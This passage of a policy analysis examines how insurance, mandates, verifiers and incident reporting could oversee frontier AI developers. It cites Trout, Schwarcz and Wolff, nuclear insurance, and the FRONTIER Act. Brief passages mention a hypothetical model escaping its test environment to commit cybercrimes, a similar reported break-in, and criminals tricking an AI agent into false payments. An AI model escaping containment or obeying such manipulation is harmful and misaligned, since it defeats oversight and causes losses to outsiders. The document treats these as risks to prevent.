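Safety research has a similar problem because competitors can copy the results. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $30 million. No developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would save up to $150 million in claims, so it could afford the project.

An accurate premium would not slow the race for market share. A developer that pays its expected losses as a premium faces the same choice between speed and safety as one that pays them directly. Trout argues that to change that choice, insurers have to require precautions, fund research or lobby for stricter rules.

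Trout expects insurance to help less where the victims are the developer's customers, because customers can punish a careless company by leaving. If an AI agent keeps deleting files, businesses will stop paying for it. But a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no dealings with the developer. Trout therefore thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders.

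Whether insurers make the effort to supervise policyholders depends partly on the policyholder and the risk. A few large companies with good records are easier to supervise than millions of consumers. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers struggle with harms that appear decades later, as asbestos disease did, and with criminals who adapt to new defences.

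Studies of pollution insurance support his focus on catastrophes. Some studies suggest that cover for frequent, minor pollution increased harm, while cover for large spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced it. This is some of the most direct evidence for his framework, although an engineer can inspect a storage tank far more easily than an AI model.

Mutuals have the best record of reducing losses because the policyholders own the insurer and keep the savings. Specialist insurers also do well, and even sceptics accept that both types can reduce losses. A monopoly insurer can help too, since no rival can profit from its safety work.

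However, a monopoly insurer may prefer low safety standards if the law makes developers pay only when they were negligent. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, the others may start to look careless, and the insurer could face more claims because it covers them too. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise insurance costs so much that it hurts the people it should protect. But Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian working group on AI policy that, without any liability, insurance alone would not make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause.

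### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout doesn't expect insurers to take on this role without a law that requires developers to buy cover. He compares two versions of such a law:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must buy cover** | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| **Which harms** | A wide variety, including many small ones | Specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
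| **Minimum cover** | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| **Exclusions** | Insurers may add many | None for the specified catastrophes |
| **Who may provide it** | Any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only highly rated insurers that the developer does not own |

He predicts that under the broad mandate, insurers would exclude catastrophes and compete to cover other losses. They would put little work into understanding the risk beforehand and instead learn from claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own and are too close to them to act as a check.

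The narrow mandate would require cover that nobody sells. From his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks developers might get a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $100 million policy would then cost $6 million to $10 million a year, less than the $10.9 million calculated earlier for an insurer with no other business. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

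The government would therefore have to get a new insurer set up. Trout proposes that it encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the government makes ordinary insurers pool their money and offer the cover. Developers would pay more for cover than in a mutual, and the association would probably do less to prevent losses.

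A $2 billion policy would still give the insurer too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It saves society $100 million a year on average, but the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it, because its payout is capped at $2 billion and it therefore saves only $2 million a year.

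Trout replies that above some level of damage, more liability would not make anyone more careful. But in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), he put that level at around $200 billion, a hundred times the minimum in his mandate. A mutual would have somewhat stronger incentives than its policy limit suggests, because its owners would also suffer from the public reaction to a catastrophe.

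### The objection from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to do little for AI safety because they did little for cybersecurity. For many years, most companies did not have to report cyberattacks unless personal data leaked, so insurers lacked the data to predict them. Insurers' questionnaires also missed important technical details, so insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry. As a result, companies that spent more on security often saved little on insurance.

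Insurers also had trouble finding out which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff partly blame the lawyers whom insurers supply to run the investigation after an attack. These lawyers may not want a written record of which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use it in court. Avoiding that record can reduce the cost of one claim but deprive the insurer of evidence that would help prevent the next.

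Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same from AI insurers. A developer's insurer might pay for good lawyers and require some symbolic safeguards, which would reduce the developer's liability without making its models safer. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer disclosure laws like California's SB 53.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees about the lawyers and supports the same laws, but he thinks crude pricing is better than none. Even a premium based only on a developer's size and how widely businesses use its models would rise as the developer takes on more risk. He thinks this could slow the race between developers.

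A premium based on the number of users would probably have little effect on how a developer behaves. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million for every 10 million users, and those users bring the developer $500 million in revenue. The premium is only 0.2 percent of that revenue, so it is unlikely to slow the developer's growth. It also gives the developer no reason to make its models safer, because a safe model and a dangerous one with the same number of users cost the same to insure.

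Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could price some AI risks well, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent. They disagree with Trout mainly about catastrophes, for which they expect insurers to offer small policies and do little to oversee the companies they insure, as cyber insurers did. Trout largely agrees that insurers will do this if they have a choice, but he thinks an insurer that had to cover a catastrophe would work hard to prevent it.

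### What insurers did in three industries

Electrical safety is an often-cited example of insurers acting as regulators. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, according to Trout and colleagues. Property insurers also paid to develop standards and certificates for electrical equipment. The insurance industry wrote many of the fire-safety standards that builders, courts and lawmakers later adopted.

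Insurers deserve credit for those standards, but the number of fires the standards prevented is harder to establish because wiring, building materials and firefighting improved over the same decades. Electrical products were also easier to certify than AI models because a lamp stays the same after it passes a test. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their AI models almost every week.

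Nuclear power is a closer analogy for AI catastrophes. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, has a monopoly on the liability cover that plants must buy. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on what the engineers find. Its engineering ratings correlate with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so they seem to reflect real differences between plants, but the correlation doesn't show that the surcharges made plants safer.

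The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utilities founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

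Trout writes that serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90 percent, "in no small part thanks to insurers". Insurers probably helped, since they inspected plants and made INPO membership a condition of cover. But the NRC, which can shut a plant down, also supervised them, and the utilities had their own reasons to avoid another accident. The firing of the executives is stronger evidence of INPO's power than of the insurers'.

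Cyber insurance offers the weakest evidence that insurers could oversee AI developers. Trout takes insurers' agreement on a few basic controls, such as multi-factor authentication, as proof that they can find lasting safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff judge insurers' efforts to find such safeguards largely ineffective. Insurers made cyber coverage profitable again, but higher premiums could explain that even if no customer became safer.

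Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further and argue that insurers can profit from cybercrime, because the ransoms they pay fund more attacks, which increase the demand for insurance. Trout notes that other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately increase risk. The ransomware losses of 2020 hurt insurers badly, so they have good reason to prevent surges. They have less reason to object to a high but steady level of crime, which they can build into the price.

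### What an insurer could demand from a developer

An insurer would give each frontier developer plenty of attention because there are so few of these companies. It could ask to test a new model before release and to inspect the security around the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It could also require prompt notice of serious incidents and require that no employee acting alone be able to copy the weights. An inspector can check compliance with that rule, whereas a promise to "release models responsibly" would be almost impossible to enforce.

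Assessing cyber risk can already require "intrusive access to firms' internal systems", according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). An AI developer might resist an inspection because the inspector could see its trade secrets and visit a competitor the following month. Nuclear inspectors raise less concern because utilities in different regions rarely compete for customers.

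A yearly inspection would also miss many changes to the models. Ball suggests regulating the company instead of each model, and an insurer could likewise assess the company. It could examine how the developer tests its models, who can stop a release and whether anyone has ever done so. The findings of such a review stay valid for longer than those of a test of one model, but the review can become mere paperwork if the insurer never checks a decision against the evidence.

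Frontier developers can afford excellent lawyers, who may try to keep an investigation from the insurer after an incident. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. That would give the insurer some leverage, although the developer might give up a small claim rather than create a document that victims could use in a larger lawsuit.

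An insurer's last resort is to refuse cover, which is a weak threat to a frontier developer. Suppose the insurer in the opening case demands four more weeks of testing before a release. If the new model would earn $50 million a week, and the developer can't recover the lost sales later, the delay costs $200 million. The policy pays at most $100 million, so the developer would do better to release the model uninsured, even if it were certain to face a $100 million claim.

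Developers can decline voluntary insurance, so an insurer can enforce only conditions that cost the developer less than the cover is worth to it. A developer might accept a $300,000 security inspection but would not accept a long delay. Competition weakens the insurer's position further. An insurer that covers five developers paying equal premiums loses a fifth of its premium income if one leaves for a less demanding rival.

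Refusing cover gives an insurer more influence when a third party requires the insurance. A mortgage lender usually won't lend on an uninsured house, so an insurer can stop a sale by declining to cover the house. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a hospital that wants to use AI, but not of frontier developers, which already operate with far less cover than they might need.

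Mandatory insurance would make refusing cover a much stronger threat, perhaps too strong. If only one insurer sold the required cover, it could shut down a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and the government would be under great pressure to overrule the insurer. Trout also notes that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer, because insurers' partial exemption from US antitrust law does not extend to boycotts.

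INPO's method might be more useful than outright refusal. A mutual could agree with its members that if a developer ignored a serious warning, the mutual would take it to the developer's board. But INPO could also go to the NRC, which licenses nuclear plants, whereas no US agency licenses AI developers.

### How secrecy affects private oversight

An insurer that can't learn which models the government has designated can't set special conditions for them. Suppose five developers each have one new model, and one of the models is over the government's threshold. An extra security control costs each developer $5 million a year. It would prevent $15 million of expected harm at the developer with the designated model and $2 million at each of the others.

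If the insurer knew the designation, it could require the control only where it does the most good, for a net benefit of $10 million. Without that knowledge, it might require the control from everyone, which would cost $25 million and prevent only $23 million of harm. The insurer could instead require the control for any model that its developer publicly rates as highly capable in cybersecurity. If that covered the designated model and one other, the control would cost $10 million and prevent $17 million of harm, for a net benefit of $7 million. This would work only if developers rated their models honestly, and a rule that made a high rating expensive would give them a reason to rate their models too low.

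Secrecy could also give a developer an excuse to withhold information. If an insurer asks for the results of a hacking test and the developer says it isn't allowed to share them, the insurer can't easily tell whether the law forbids it or the developer would rather not. The insurer might have the same problem if the developer restricts access to the model during a government review.

Nuclear insurance suggests that an insurer can sometimes judge safety by itself. The insurers' engineering ratings correlate with both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and a safety index that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations usually keeps private. But nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with well-understood machinery. An insurer's first inspections of an AI developer would be much less reliable.

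In other areas, an insurer may not need the government's finding. The executive order's test covers only cyber capability, although the unpublished framework reportedly considers other national security risks. An insurer could investigate whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or whether a developer notices when its AI agents ignore instructions. An insurer that had to pay for those harms would have a reason to investigate even if the government didn't.

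An insurer could also inspect how a developer contains its models, which a test of hacking skill would not show. Trout's 2025 paper described a hypothetical model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The break-in at Hugging Face seven months later followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. An insurer that had worked through Trout's scenario would have had a reason to inspect OpenAI's test environment.

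Private oversight might be no more open than the government's. Insurance contracts are usually confidential, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations doesn't normally publish its ratings. A developer would at least know what its insurer required, whereas it may never see a government threshold. The public might still learn no more than it does now.

### Certificates and licensed regulators

Ball proposes a different form of private oversight, in which the government authorises several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary. A certified developer would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect it from lawsuits over harm users cause by misusing its models. Ball wants the bodies to compete, with safeguards to stop them from doing so by lowering their standards.

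Protection from misuse claims offers developers a larger reward than an insurance discount. The developer in the opening case might accept four weeks of extra testing for a certificate that protected it from billions of dollars in such claims. But insurers would then have no reason to care about misuse, since the developer would no longer owe anything for it. Victims would have to recover their losses from the person who misused the model, who may be unknown or penniless. Unlike an insurer, a certifier that made a mistake would not have to pay for the harm.

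In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the goals and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed to meet them. A developer could choose its regulator, but because it would have to buy oversight from one, it could not avoid oversight by insuring itself. The government would still need to judge whether each regulator was meeting those goals, which is difficult when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

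## Giving insurers evidence while the threshold stays secret

Private regulators and insurers can oversee a developer only if they have evidence about its models. The government has a fair reason to hide its hacking benchmark, because both attackers and developers could exploit it. But officials could release other information, and insurers could collect some evidence themselves.

The earlier example of developers who each want $500 million of cover helps show what each option is worth. One in five developers has a designated model and an expected loss of $20 million a year. The others have an expected loss of $5 million a year and go without cover if the price is above $7 million.

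### Publishing the result but not the test

The smallest disclosure would be a list of designated models, or an official letter that a developer could show its insurer. Insurers could then price designated and undesignated models separately, and every developer would buy coverage. The letter would have to distinguish a model below the threshold from one that the government never tested.

A public list would partly reveal the threshold. If a model that completes 60 percent of a public set of hacking tasks is on the list, and one that completes 55 percent is not, the threshold is probably near that level of skill. A confidential letter would leak less, although brokers and reinsurers would probably also see it.

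Disclosure could also discourage testing, which is voluntary. A developer that expects a designation to add $15 million a year to its premium has a reason not to submit its model, unless insurers charge untested developers as much as designated ones.

De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The figures would not name any models, but insurers could still use them to adjust prices. If only 10 percent of developers turned out to have a designated model, rather than the 20 percent insurers had assumed, the average price would fall from $8 million to $6.5 million and the safer developers could buy cover. Figures on delays would help insurers price interruption cover. If 2 of 40 reviews lasted more than 30 days, an insurer could start from a 5 percent chance of a long delay. However, there are so few frontier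 developers that a count such as "four of five" would nearly identify the ones it described.

Risk bands would give insurers more information than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose half the designated developers each have an expected loss of $12 million and the other half $28 million each. At a single price of $20 million, the less risky half would leave, because they would pay at most $16.8 million. Pricing each band separately would keep them as customers.

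But each extra boundary is another that attackers can locate and developers can stay just below. Bands also need a precise test. Suppose the boundary is a 25 percent success rate on a simulated attack, and testers make ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would land in the higher band about a third of the time.

### A public screen beside a classified test

De Mooy also cites export controls, under which the government published limits for encryption strength and computer hardware but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise keep the hacking benchmark secret but publish a limit on computing power or general capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

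The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning towards the total. A developer therefore could not avoid regulation by training a model to just below the limit and then using much more computing power to improve it, but some improvements need very little. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the limit but not lower it. As better algorithms allow developers to build equally capable models with less computing power, a larger share of dangerous models could fall below the limit.

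A compute threshold would hardly change a developer's premium. The leading developers all train very large models, so the threshold would not separate the riskier developers from the rest. Its main use is to determine who has to produce other evidence, such as audits.

### Clearing an underwriter

The government could give security clearances to a few people at an insurer and show them the test results. But the price might then reveal the secret. A colleague who saw one developer pay $20 million and another $5 million could guess which had a designated model. Insurers also invest in shares, and an employee who knew that the government was about to restrict a listed company's model would have inside information.

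Some of the largest reinsurers, including Munich Re, are foreign and would face a further obstacle because the United States restricts foreign-owned companies' access to classified information.

Cleared staff would be more useful at a modelling firm, which could combine the results for all AI models into one estimate of the likelihood of a large AI-assisted cyberattack. In the hypothetical book of 1,000 policies, raising the yearly chance of a shared loss from 0.4 to 0.8 percent increased the total premium from $81 million to $572 million. A modeller could correct that probability without naming a developer. The government would have to agree that the combined estimate was unclassified. Otherwise every insurer that used it would need cleared staff, which was Ulrich's objection to putting secret intelligence in terrorism models.

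US companies have received classified threat information before, with mixed results. In a 2011 pilot, the NSA supplied classified signs of known attacks to help protect defence contractors' networks. The Washington Post reported in January 2012 that a Carnegie Mellon University study of the pilot, done for the Pentagon, found that the NSA's data helped detect few attacks that the companies would have missed using their own data.

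A 2013 executive order opened a similar programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, to all critical infrastructure sectors. Approved service providers used the secret data to block attacks, so their customers did not need to see it. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the programme had grown slowly and that its data was inconsistent in quality. The programme shows that a cleared intermediary can use secrets on behalf of uncleared customers. It is weaker evidence about insurance, because an insurer needs to know how often attacks succeed rather than how to recognise them.

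The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that another group of cleared outsiders, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Their checks could make the designation more reliable but would not by themselves give insurers any information. The paper also proposes that a federal standards agency publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital's cyber insurer could then judge whether the hospital is likely to get early access to a model that could help it find its security flaws.

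### Verifiers and auditors

An independent verifier could examine a developer's confidential evidence and give the insurer only an opinion. CSIS wants governments to license such bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored the CSIS report.

AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy research lead Miles Brundage, campaigns for similar audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, and that insurers and business customers could push developers towards audits even without a law. But insurers probably have little leverage over frontier developers.

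*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such an audit, which would cover a company's information security, its safety decisions and the models it uses internally, as well as its released products.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI. The levels measure how far a reader can trust the audit, not how safe the developer is, so a very thorough audit may still find very poor safeguards. An underwriter could estimate the expected loss from the audit's findings and use the assurance level to decide how much ambiguity load to add.

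An imperfect opinion can be enough to sort developers. Suppose a verifier approves 90 percent of the developers without a designated model and 30 percent of those with one. Of 100 developers, 78 pass, and 6 of those have a designated model. The average price of cover for this group is about $6.2 million, so the safer developers buy it. If the verifier instead approves 70 percent of the developers with a designated model, the average price rises to about $7.4 million and the safer developers don't buy it.

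Developers would have a reason to choose a lenient verifier. Gabriel Weil has warned that they could shop around for one, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. This overstates the difference, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission had formally recognised the main agencies since the 1970s and gained broader powers over them in 2006. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests a stronger remedy, in which the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

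The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. The public would get a redacted version of the six-monthly reports.

An insurer could easily misread a favourable report, because the bill treats a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Suppose two models each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, or $1 billion of expected harm a year. If one brings $5 billion of benefits a year and the other $500 million, only the first would pass, although both are equally risky to insure. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so an insurer that relied on a careless report could not recover its loss from the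 verifier.

Verification can also change a premium by affecting legal liability. CSIS describes an Ohio bill under which a verified developer or deployer would be presumed not liable for harms the verification covered. If this presumption halved victims' chance of winning in court, it would roughly halve the insurer's expected payments, even if the AI caused just as much harm. Anthropic's June framework opposes such protection.

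### What incident reports could add

The incident database proposed by CSIS would combine voluntary, anonymous reports with mandatory reports of severe incidents. The voluntary part would be modeled on the US aviation reporting system. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year in return for anonymity and some protection from penalties.

Near misses are useful because they are much more common than losses. Suppose 20 models a year escape from their test environments, and one escape in 100 causes an insured loss. An insurer would wait five years on average for a claim, but it would notice within a year if escapes doubled to 40. It would still have to guess how often an escape causes a loss.

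Developers and governments disagree about what counts as a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control over a frontier model, which would probably include the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic would allow 15 days and count a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. Illinois already requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, under a law signed in July.

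Insurers might learn little from the federal reports, which would go confidentially to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who asked for them. Congress would get anonymous totals once a year, but an underwriter could not calculate a loss rate from those totals without figures on costs and use. An insurer could require its customers to send it a copy of each report, although customers who expected a higher premium might then report less.

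CSIS argues that most AI incident reports would not help attackers, but that a report on how thieves copied a model's weights could. So the severe incidents that matter most to a developer's insurer are also the hardest to share.

### What Congress might pass

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to CSIS, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also extend to 2035 a law that protects companies that share data on cyber threats. Trout and colleagues want a long extension of that law so that companies can set up a centre for sharing information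 about threats to AI.

In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require a verifier only for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Smaller frontier developers would need a yearly audit if they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. The audit would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework but would not assess the quality of the framework.

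Under the bill, developers would normally publish a risk report with each new model, but they could postpone publication if they released the model confidentially for security reasons. The Commerce Department would still receive the report, but an insurer might not have it while only trusted partners could use the model.

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote on the bill in September and new rules on containing models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Eleven other AI or related bills may have moved faster, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those approved in committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. De Mooy mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce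 Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents but would not give insurers the reports.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, although Anthropic's June framework had suggested exploring a licence. Without licensing, insurers would have to judge for themselves which evaluators to trust.

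Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both houses. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely since the November elections, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

Even if the FRONTIER Act became law as early as March 2027, insurers might not see a verifier's report until 2029. The Commerce Department would have about six months to write the rules for licensing verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have up to six months to report. Connecticut plans to start licensing verifiers in July 2027, but under its voluntary pilot they will check particular uses of AI, so the pilot should help deployers' insurers more than developers'.

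### Pricing safeguards and use

An insurer can price what a policyholder allows its AI to do without waiting for Congress. Suppose criminals trick a company's AI agent into making 10 false payments a year, averaging $30,000 each. The expected loss is $300,000. If the agent needs human approval for any payment above $10,000, and staff catch the false ones they review, the expected loss is at most $100,000. Even if better hacking tools doubled the number of false payments, it would be at most $200,000.

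Approvals slow the company's work, so it might relax the limit after buying the policy. The insurer could make the limit a condition of cover and check the payment records to see whether the company keeps to it.

Such limits also reduce losses that hit many customers at once. If one fault caused 50 false payments at each of 400 companies, and the payments averaged $30,000, the total loss would be $600 million without the limit and at most $200 million with it. The insurer could calculate both figures without knowing how likely the fault was.

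A developer's insurer could similarly adjust the premium based on how many people can use a new model, how well the developer protects the model's weights and how quickly it closes a criminal's account. But a developer cannot set payment limits for all its customers, so its insurer would have less control over the size of a loss.

| Evidence | Deployer's policy | Developer's policy | Losses that arrive together |
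|---|---|---|---|
| Designation or risk band | Little use for routine errors | Separates riskier developers from safer ones | Nothing on how many customers share a model |
| Yearly review figures | Help to price interruptions | Help to set an average price | Nothing on how many customers share a model |
| Public computing limit | Almost no use | Shows who must produce other evidence | No use |
| Cleared staff at a modelling firm | Help to price cyberattacks | Little use if the firm releases only industry-wide estimates | Help to estimate the chance of a large cyberattack |
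| Verifier's opinion | Useful if it covers the deployer's own system | Helps to judge safeguards | May reveal a weakness that several developers share |
| Incident reports | Help to price frequent errors, if they include costs and use | Show near misses | Show which failures have spread |
| Safeguards and use | Reduce the frequency and size of losses | Help with access and security | Limit the size of each customer's loss |
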